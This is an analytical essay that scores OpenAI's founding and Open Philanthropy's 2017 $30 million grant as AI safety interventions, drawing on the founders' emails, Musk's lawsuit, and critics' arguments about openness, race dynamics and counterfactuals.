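# OpenAI's founding and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, judged as AI safety interventions

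## The two decisions and what it means to score them

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Eleven people founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, among them the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work), safely and for everyone's benefit. In March 2017 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of Open Philanthropy's money.

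Both decisions were safety interventions, meaning actions that people took at least in part to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. OpenAI has since become a frontier lab, one of the few organisations that train the most capable AI models. People who share the founders' fears disagree about whether either decision reduced the danger or mainly intensified competition among AI developers and made those developers more respectable.

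### The founding and the grant

In 2015, OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. The year before, it had bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis and two partners had started in 2010 with the open aim of building AGI. Google already had the money, the computers and many of the best researchers. If AGI turned out to be as powerful as the founders expected, one company, and perhaps one or two people at the top of it, would hold power that nobody else could check. Musk also thought that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, took the dangers too lightly. In July 2026, Musk still said that he had backed OpenAI to offset what was then Google's near-total grip on AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

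The 2017 grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy (2017) published the other terms. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy intended to review the grant informally each year and more deeply at the end of the term. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly moving it in that direction.

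OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

The main events run as follows.

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and seven others found OpenAI.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces its grant and Karnofsky's board seat.
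- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board after a dispute over control.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft begins to invest.
- 2020: The three-year term of the grant ends.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, a rival lab.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Musk launches another rival, xAI.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman as chief executive, and he returns within days.
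- February 2024: Musk sues OpenAI.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its business into a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit holds about a quarter.
- May 2026: A jury finds that Musk sued too late.
- June 2026: OpenAI files confidentially for a stock market listing, as reported by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*.
- September 2026: Altman rules out a listing that year, as reported by Pearl (2026), in *Rumored Round of Funding Could Make OpenAI More Valuable Than Anthropic Again*.
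- December 2026: OpenAI is still a private company.

### What a score measures

Scoring a decision means estimating how much it changed the risk of catastrophe compared with the counterfactual, which is what would probably have happened without it. For example, a bather who pulls a drowning swimmer out of a lake has saved a life if nobody else was there to help, but has made little difference if a lifeguard was about to reach the swimmer. If R₀ is the risk without the decision and R₁ is the risk with it, the score is R₀ − R₁, which is positive if the decision reduced the risk.

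Estimates of R₀ and R₁ can be wrong in size, which is normal, or in direction. A sign error is judging that an action will help when its net effect is harm, or the reverse. Someone who throws water on burning oil to put out the fire spreads it instead, and throwing more water, or throwing it sooner, makes things worse. The charge against OpenAI's founders is so serious because, if they got the sign wrong, their talent and money added to the damage.

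Three mechanisms recur in the argument over whether the two decisions helped or harmed AI safety. The first is acceleration, which is how much sooner an action brought about a given level of AI capability. If a second crew gets a road open in March that would otherwise have opened in June, the acceleration is three months. For AI, the lost months matter if safety researchers needed them and their own work did not speed up by as much.

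A race dynamic is competition in which developers cut safety work or release earlier for fear that a rival will get there first. Even careful editors at two newspapers chasing the same story can fall into one, each printing before checking the facts because the other paper might print that night.

Legitimation means making an activity respectable, so that more people join it, fund it or tolerate it. If the most admired family in a town enrols its children at a new school that others had doubts about, other parents may follow without learning anything new about the teaching. Something similar could happen when people known for worrying about AI put their names and money behind a company that builds it.

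We can also judge a decision ex ante, by what its makers could know at the time, or ex post, by what followed. Suppose a founder in 2015 had good reason to believe that a new lab had an 80% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 20% chance of raising it by two. The expected reduction in risk is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points, so on these invented figures the founder should go ahead, despite a one-in-five chance of making the world worse off. A bad result therefore does not prove that the decision was bad ex ante, but it is some evidence that the estimate was off, and stronger evidence if people warned of that result beforehand.

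An ex post score for OpenAI can only be provisional, because neither the catastrophe its founders feared nor the safe arrival of AGI they hoped for has happened. Nobody can yet say what good the company's non-profit foundation will do with its assets, which an OpenAI lawyer put at roughly $200 billion in closing arguments in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Even if AGI arrived safely, the score would remain uncertain, because a world that got through a 10% risk of catastrophe looks much like one that got through a 1% risk.

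### Why there are two scores

Open Philanthropy bought a position in an organisation the founders had already created, so the two decisions need different comparisons. Scoring the founding means comparing what happened with a world without OpenAI, in which Google and DeepMind carry on and some other newcomer may or may not appear. For the grant, the alternative is a world where OpenAI exists but has $30 million less to spend, and someone else, or nobody, has Karnofsky's board seat.

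The two scores can therefore have opposite signs. OpenAI may have made AI more dangerous on the whole, while Karnofsky made OpenAI less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. Or OpenAI may have been worth founding, while Open Philanthropy may have gained no influence from the grant and only lent its reputation to a lab that would have done the same things without the money.

They probably differ in size too. Judging OpenAI's founding means counting nearly everything OpenAI has done, while the grant-makers are responsible for much less. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources and said it was comfortable with its own share of the funding, which suggests that its money alone had little effect on the pace of research. It may still have had some effect, because Open Philanthropy described most of OpenAI's work in 2017 as advancing the state of the art,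 and general support helps pay for whatever the recipient does. Open Philanthropy also gave up whatever else $30 million would have bought, at a time when its other grants on AI risk were much smaller.

The ex ante standard is also stricter for the grant, because more evidence was available by then. In 2015 the founders had a plan and a list of people to hire. Before deciding on the grant in 2017, Open Philanthropy visited a working laboratory, questioned its leaders, and asked other AI labs and safety groups what they thought of it.

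Scoring is also difficult because other people made decisions between the founding and its outcomes. The founders did not decide in 2015 to release ChatGPT or to take Microsoft's money. Those events still count towards the founding in an ex post score if they would not have happened without it, but in an ex ante score they count only as far as a careful person in 2015 could have foreseen something like them.

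### Musk's lawsuit and the limits of the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI*, listed in federal court as *Musk v. Altman*. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business that made them rich. At trial in spring 2026, he accused them and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust (diverting money from the charitable purpose it was given for) and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought about $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from the board. He also wanted the court to strip OpenAI of its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

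According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing.

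So the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed a charity or whether OpenAI made the world safer. The second question barely came up, because Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it, was outside the scope of the trial.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A week later, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase of the trial, on antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). In late July, The News International still described the appeal as planned, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling since. The unfinished antitrust claims may be part of the reason, because a party in federal court normally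 can't appeal until there is a final judgment on all claims.

Tom's Hardware counted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and internal notes among the exhibits in the case, but lawyers chose them to win an argument about money and promises. The pretrial rulings in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* give an idea of how the selection worked. One magistrate judge's ruling forced OpenAI to hand over planning documents about its move to a for-profit structure. Another blocked OpenAI from seeking more information about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. An OpenAI co-founder fought over how much he had to say in a second deposition. A thoughtful exchange about AI accidents that helped neither side could easily have been left out, so the absence of one from the exhibits is weak evidence that nobody had such an exchange.

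OpenAI has also published some of the emails, which it selected in a different way, and its copies do not always match the court exhibits. A reader noticed that one message from Sutskever has "even" in OpenAI's version and "given" in the court exhibit. Reports of how much Musk donated range from $38 million to $45 million.

The witnesses had large financial interests. Brockman valued his holding in OpenAI at about $30 billion, AP reported. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that in 2018 Musk had wanted to race towards AGI in a way Achiam found reckless. Under cross-examination, Achiam valued his own stake at more than $50 million, according to KTVU. Musk owns a competitor. In July 2026 he said that founding OpenAI ended up speeding the race. His remark deserves some weight because it amounts to admitting that his own plan failed, but it also serves his interests in a long feud with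 the company.

Memory is also a problem. The Ringer (2026) quoted a tally of 150 to 200 answers like "I don't recall", nearly all from Musk's side of the case. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive document had emerged, and the judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe.

The evidence on the grant is even thinner. Former board members testified about Altman's dismissal in 2023, but that happened years after the grant's term had ended. The fullest account of the grant is Open Philanthropy's own, which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. In it, Open Philanthropy admits that explaining the full reasoning behind the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult", and it discloses close personal ties. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano,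 who were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have given him a better view of OpenAI than an outside funder could normally get, and they may also have made him slower to think badly of it. Board meetings are confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of what he argued for there or whether it changed anyone's decisions.

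## What the founders and the grant-makers expected, and who objected

OpenAI's founders thought a new laboratory would make AI safer, and Open Philanthropy thought a board seat would make OpenAI safer. To test either belief against events, we must first restate it as predictions that could turn out to be false. "OpenAI will benefit humanity" is too vague to test, but one dangerous release would count against the prediction that "OpenAI's board will stop the release of a dangerous system."

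In 2015 and 2016, OpenAI's founders wrote down much of what they expected. They turn out to have been wrong about some things and less naive about others than they sounded in public. People often overlook this and infer the founders' aims from the results. They reason that the founders must have been after money because OpenAI became enormously valuable, and that the talk of openness must have been a trick because OpenAI stopped publishing its most important research. But if a result was unintended, treating it as a secret aim hides the mistaken belief that led to it.

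### What the founders wrote to each other

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator (YC), told Musk by email that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to hire many of the 50 best researchers, pay them as a start-up would, and give the technology to the world through a non-profit. He also said that the project would support all regulation. Tech Emails, an archive of court documents, lists the message among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

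Even if nobody can stop AI, a second builder lowers the risk only if it finishes first and takes more care than Google would have, or if its presence makes Google take more care. In his email, Altman said little about why his group would be more careful than Google.

On 24 June, Altman said he wanted the project to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". A team of seven to ten people would start work under five overseers: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. The researchers could get rich, but not from the particular things they built, which Altman thought would reduce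 the conflict of interest. Whoever ran the team would probably not sit on the governing board. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

The first plan for preventing one or two people from controlling AGI was to have five people control it. Moskovitz, who largely funds Open Philanthropy, was already among those five people 21 months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant.

By November Altman had proposed a more specific safeguard, a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. The board would consist of Musk, Altman, Sutskever and two outsiders. In his reply, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk did not address the bylaw. He worried that paying people partly in YC stock would muddy their incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. The bylaw was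 still only a proposal, but it makes a good prediction because it specifies who would refuse a dangerous release and when.

Two days later, Brockman told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. He thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk answered that the launch announcement should promise $1 billion rather than $100 million, so that the lab would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The founders wanted both to calm the competition and to be taken seriously as competitors, and they do not seem to have noticed that the second aim might get in the way of the first.

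Musk's reason for taking part was mostly fear of Google. Fortune (2026) reported that he testified in 2026 that OpenAI began because Larry Page had insulted him, calling him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of machines. Musk was a litigant describing an old quarrel, so his account deserves some suspicion, but his emails from February 2016 are consistent with it. On the 19th he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. On the 22nd he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

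He gave no evidence in that email that DeepMind had such a philosophy. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, called most of what the founders wrote about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) described Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. De Freitas was defending his old colleagues, and even a well-meaning founder can end up with dangerous power or lose control of his company to its owner. But if OpenAI's founders misjudged Hassabis, they overestimated the risk of leaving Google without a rival, and therefore the good that a rival could do.

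They also misjudged what AGI would cost. Replying to Musk on 19 February, Sutskever wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He thought that top people produced those ideas, and that huge computer clusters helped but mattered less. If so, a non-profit living on donations could hope to compete. By July 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, although he still believed that AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. OpenAI now says that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions.

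### The argument about openness

The loudest early dispute was about the word "open" in OpenAI's name. Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraph, and both drafts promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". The release of 11 December 2015 added a safety condition. In the text that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted for the Future of Life Institute, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. The announcement on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) now reads "as possible", without "safely", which makes the founders' aims look slightly less cautious than the ones they announced.

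The founders were less careful in speech than in writing. In a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would help a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit, and Altman answered that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check, just as most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else would be far more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

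Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a small mistake, and they post the instructions to every household.

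In Alexander's version of the AI race, Dr. Good tests his system until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral skips the tests. Skipping tests is faster, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead. If he publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

How much this matters depends on whether there is a hard takeoff, which is what Alexander called a sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. He thought one was plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cow-like minds to early humans with spears, but getting from there to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. Once researchers can build an AI as clever as a cow, they may only need to make it bigger. In a hard takeoff, many roughly equal AIs would have little time to restrain one another. Testing would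 also be harder, because a system that behaves well at cow level may not behave well a month later, when it is far more capable.

Alexander then asked what the founders were afraid of. He argued that an ordinary monopoly need not last, since Microsoft had looked unbeatable until Apple and Google overtook it, and governments can break companies up. If the founders feared an AI strong enough to defeat a government before it could react, he argued, they were already assuming a hard takeoff, in which case publishing the research was the worst thing to do. This is the best part of his case, though it relies on governments noticing in time and being willing to act. He also thought rule by Google would be much less bad than extinction, and the founders feared both.

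Alexander argued against giving research away, which does not show that a second lab would be harmful if it kept its work to itself. He quoted the mission statement without the word "safely", so either he cut it or OpenAI had already changed the statement. His reading was still fair, because he also had Altman's unconditional promise to Levy. He ended less sure than he began, allowing that the founders might know something he did not, or that reckless teams might already be rushing ahead and OpenAI was a desperate attempt to get some safety work done anyway.

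The essay reached the founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis sent Musk a link to it, warning that open-sourcing AI was no magic solution to the safety problem and might increase the danger. His name was blacked out in the copies released in 2024 but appears in the version shown in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). As the head of the rival lab, Hassabis had an obvious interest in OpenAI being less of a threat, but Alexander had made the same argument and had no lab to protect.

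Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He agreed that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with overwhelming amounts of hardware, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sutskever still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

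OpenAI has since quoted this exchange to show that Musk never expected it to open-source AGI, and it is right on that narrow point. Three weeks after the launch, its leaders were already planning to become less open, so greed alone does not explain its later secrecy. They were slower to correct what Altman had told Levy. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but perhaps not later. Sutskever's plan was also incomplete, because he did not say how OpenAI would know that it was getting close to AGI. In a hard takeoff, it might find out too late.

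The computer scientist Hibbard (2016) defended openness on its merits in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted overwhelming public opinion against large, secret AI projects, and he expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. If he was right about the computing, Dr. Amoral would need that as well as a download. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that the safety community was divided over openness, and she thought many people were right to fear a concentration of power over AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warned that openness could make a race worse by tempting competitors to accept more existential risk to get ahead.

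The philosopher Patrick Lin was one of the few people who criticised the non-profit structure, in remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reposted. He asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity, and said that things could still go wrong without a profit motive.

Some doubts stayed private for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studies how to keep very powerful AI under control, welcomed OpenAI's launch in *OpenAI and other news* (2015). Its writer said he was excited, and optimistic that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research. In November 2021 he added a note calling that sentence potentially misleading. As far as he could recall, he had felt some cautious optimism and "a bunch of pessimism", and had written down only the optimism. A six-year-old memory is not strong evidence, but it is a reason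 not to count the friendly public statements of 2015 as endorsements.

### What Open Philanthropy thought it was buying

Open Philanthropy knew about the openness dispute when it made the grant. It listed Alexander's essay among its sources and said it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought that wide distribution might reduce the risk, but that institutions might also need to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since published material closer to this position, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

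Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it wanted to get close to industry labs that were openly working towards transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It saw only OpenAI and DeepMind as clear examples. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be "extraordinarily important", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy did not trust itself to plan ten or more years ahead, so it cared more about being in a position to respond to events than about any particular line of research.

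That is why Open Philanthropy valued the partnership, and Karnofsky's voice inside OpenAI, above the money. It also expected gains outside OpenAI. Safety research would look more respectable to people in machine learning, researchers who cared about it would have better careers, and Open Philanthropy would get to know the leading scientists and understand the field better. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do good even without the partnership.

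Open Philanthropy offered little argument for that last claim beyond a broad expectation that progress in AI would be good for society. It also didn't discuss in its write-up whether giving $30 million to a lab that mostly did capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) might bring dangerous AI closer or put pressure on DeepMind. It did say it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact. By that standard, a grant could have been a reasonable bet even if it achieved nothing. It is harder to excuse a grant that did harm, because a small chance of great benefit has to outweigh the chance of damage as well as the cost.

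Open Philanthropy set three questions for its follow-up. Had the partnership changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, or concretely changed what OpenAI did? Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups? How closely did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main issues about AI risk?

These tests are better than those most funders publish, but they are easy to pass. The grant would pass the first if Open Philanthropy learned something from it, even if nothing changed at OpenAI. OpenAI could pass the second by racing harder than anyone else, and agreement with its leaders might mean that they had persuaded Karnofsky rather than the other way round. Only the renewal test, whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk, came close to checking whether the lab was making things worse.

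The personal ties matter because Open Philanthropy's view of OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best candidates rested, by its own account, largely on the opinions of its technical advisers. Those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who lived with Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy also consulted outsiders, but a reader cannot tell how much its judgement of OpenAI came from people who worked at OpenAI.

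Open Philanthropy could also have funded only safety research, which is what OpenAI had first requested money for. It would have had less influence, but it would have known how its money would be used.

### The objections to the grant

In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

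If it did, OpenAI had given DeepMind a credible rival. A lab with a rival close behind may not dare to stop and check its work before doing something dangerous, as a lab with a comfortable lead can. Each lab might also hurry because it trusted itself more than the other. By publishing its results, OpenAI was helping to create more rivals, some of whom might care less about safety.

Hoffman then thought it more likely that OpenAI's research would not lead towards superintelligence, and in that case the harm he saw was distraction. People who wanted to help would see a famous lab presenting ordinary AI research as safety work, and smaller groups working on the hard problem would struggle to attract money and staff. Karnofsky would also spend time at OpenAI that he could have spent elsewhere. Hoffman wrote that none of the many people he had talked to in the AI risk community were willing to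 say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as originally conceived was a good idea.

Christiano, speaking for himself, replied in the comments. He agreed that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment, and that more groups are usually harder to coordinate than fewer. But he thought Hoffman exaggerated the effect, and that a new group with good enough intentions was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would really stay out just because one more player makes things worse, all else equal. Christiano thought the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than existing labs.

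This is a good reply, and it gives the founders' case a clear test, but it also makes the case depend on OpenAI's character, which outsiders could hardly measure in 2017. While defending openness, Christiano wrote that a monopoly on AI development had always been an "extremely remote" prospect, which would mean that OpenAI was founded to prevent something unlikely to happen.

Other commenters rejected Hoffman's view that the field had two players, because Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab, Microsoft and Baidu were doing serious research before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because of its effect in China, Japan and South Korea. Several people also argued that machine learning researchers would listen to safety advice from colleagues who did impressive work but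 ignore it from outsiders, an idea Open Philanthropy was relying on.

The writer Sarah Constantin objected to the process. The grant went to the employer of two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, and she wrote that it looked like nepotism from outside. She did not think personal ties were wrong in themselves, since a friend may get you an interview, but she thought the employer should then judge you by some impersonal standard. Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of the organisations and people working on AI safety. She added that a grant made to gain influence is hard to audit, because the good it does happens in private. She also worried that OpenAI's prominence would lead technical people to mistake the easier problem of controlling systems like those of 2017 for the whole of AI safety.

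In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) noted that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's funders had pledged, so he suspected that OpenAI had really traded the board seat for Open Philanthropy's endorsement. One commenter replied that pledges are not cash, and that $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman answered that this made the grant worse, since it would then be paying for a substantial expansion of a lab that he thought increased the risk. He therefore thought the grant was a mistake whether or not the money mattered to OpenAI. But his argument only works if Karnofsky's influence was worth less than the harm, and Hoffman had no more evidence about that than Open Philanthropy did.

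By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It is usually compared with the funding for MIRI, which received $500,000 in 2016, one-sixtieth as much. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That is $1.25 million a year, compared with $10 million a year for OpenAI.

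The gap is less damning than it looks, because Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research and found it hard to evaluate. It raised the grant largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had given one piece of MIRI's work a very positive review, and it remained sceptical overall. MIRI was also too small to have easily used $10 million. The new grant was meant to cover about half its budget, which implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million a year.

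Open Philanthropy also kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small because it feared that a large one would signal a stronger endorsement than was warranted. This reason is harder to reconcile with its treatment of OpenAI. Seven months before it increased MIRI's funding, it gave OpenAI eight times as much per year as MIRI would receive after the increase, and it did not mention the same fear when explaining the OpenAI grant.

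### The predictions, and the harms that people foresaw

The table restates the main claims of 2015 to 2017, including one from a critic, because critics can be wrong too.

| Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build AGI anyway, so it is safer if a group other than Google does it first. | Altman, May 2015 | Google alone would have moved more slowly or taken as much care. |
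| Many AIs of similar strength will keep any dangerous one in check. | Altman and Musk, December 2015 | One system pulls far ahead, or rival systems fail to prevent a serious harm. |
| A non-profit will put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. | OpenAI's launch announcement, December 2015 | The lab needs investors, and their interests shape what it builds and releases. |
| The board will hold back technology that could endanger humanity. | Altman, November 2015 | The lab releases such technology without the board's consent. |
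| OpenAI can share its research now and close up before sharing becomes dangerous. | Sutskever, January 2016 | Careless developers build dangerous systems from work already published. |
| Karnofsky's presence will change what OpenAI does about safety and governance. | Open Philanthropy, March 2017 | Nobody can point to a decision that would have gone differently without him. |
| If transformative AI comes within 20 years, OpenAI will be extraordinarily important. | Open Philanthropy, March 2017 | Transformative AI arrives and OpenAI has little to do with it. |
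| A credible rival will make DeepMind less careful. | Hoffman, April 2017 | DeepMind tests its systems as thoroughly and releases them no sooner than it would have without OpenAI. |

Some of these predictions could come true without anyone benefiting. If OpenAI became extraordinarily important by making AI more dangerous, Open Philanthropy's forecast would be correct, but the grant would still look like a mistake.

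People foresaw several of the harms that critics now blame on OpenAI. Alexander and Hassabis warned that careless developers could use its published research. Bostrom described how openness could worsen a race, and Hoffman argued that OpenAI would start one just by being a serious competitor. Hoffman and Constantin also expected OpenAI to draw attention and talent away from the harder safety problems.

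Most of these warnings came after the launch, so they count more against the grant than against the founding. But the founders were not completely unaware of the problem, since Alexander noted that several of them had read Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already discussed how a race could lead developers to neglect safety. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy could draw on the general argument, Alexander's essay and more than a year of OpenAI's behaviour.

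Other harms surprised almost everyone. Lin doubted that removing the profit motive would be enough, but neither he nor the other critics predicted that the cost of computing would bring it back. OpenAI says it discovered this in early 2017, around the time Open Philanthropy announced a grant to what it described as a non-profit with significant sources of revenue. None of the critics predicted that some of OpenAI's staff would leave to found another frontier lab, or that its most consequential release would be a chatbot for the general public.

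## What would probably have happened without OpenAI or without the grant

Both scores depend on what would have happened without OpenAI or the grant. We can't observe that, but we know a good deal about who else wanted to build AGI in 2015, what money and chips they had, and what Musk and Altman did when their plans fell through.

### The world without OpenAI

If the founders had never got together and nobody had taken their place, Google would have kept a very large lead. Musk exaggerated that lead in testimony reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but figures from people close to OpenAI also suggest it was large. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told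 Musk that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading machine learning conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Google also developed the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most large language models since.

Without OpenAI, Google might have reached the same capabilities later, despite its large lead. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. A LessWrong *Book review* of it adds that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve from training bigger models, and fell behind for a while. Google would also not have been one careful team, because Brain and DeepMind were separate labs that drew on the same chips. Sutskever had heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas.

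Somebody would very probably have challenged Google anyway, though. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, one of them Sutskever, auctioned themselves after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the offers were still climbing, because he and his students wanted to work for Google. Facebook then offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought that a smaller company, Vicarious, might also be openly working towards transformative AI, as OpenAI and DeepMind were, but it knew too little about Vicarious to be sure.

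These bidders make it likely that Google would have had a rival without OpenAI, but not that the rival would have been an independent lab with a safety mission. DeepMind's founders would sell only to a buyer who promised to keep their technology out of military use and to let an independent board oversee any AGI, and Facebook refused. An independent lab was harder to fund. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, had stopped investing by late 2012, partly because it had become too expensive, and DeepMind sold itself to Google largely to get computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could raise enough money, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so we can't assume that Anthropic would exist without OpenAI.

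Facebook, now called Meta, went on to build large models of its own even though OpenAI existed, so for much of the period OpenAI added a competitor rather than replacing one. One possible defence of the founding, that OpenAI took a place a less careful company would have filled, is therefore only partly convincing.

Musk and Altman might also have founded something similar later. Musk would probably have tried again if OpenAI's launch had failed. He tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, helped found OpenAI in 2015, tried to take control of it in 2017, turned to AI at Tesla in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

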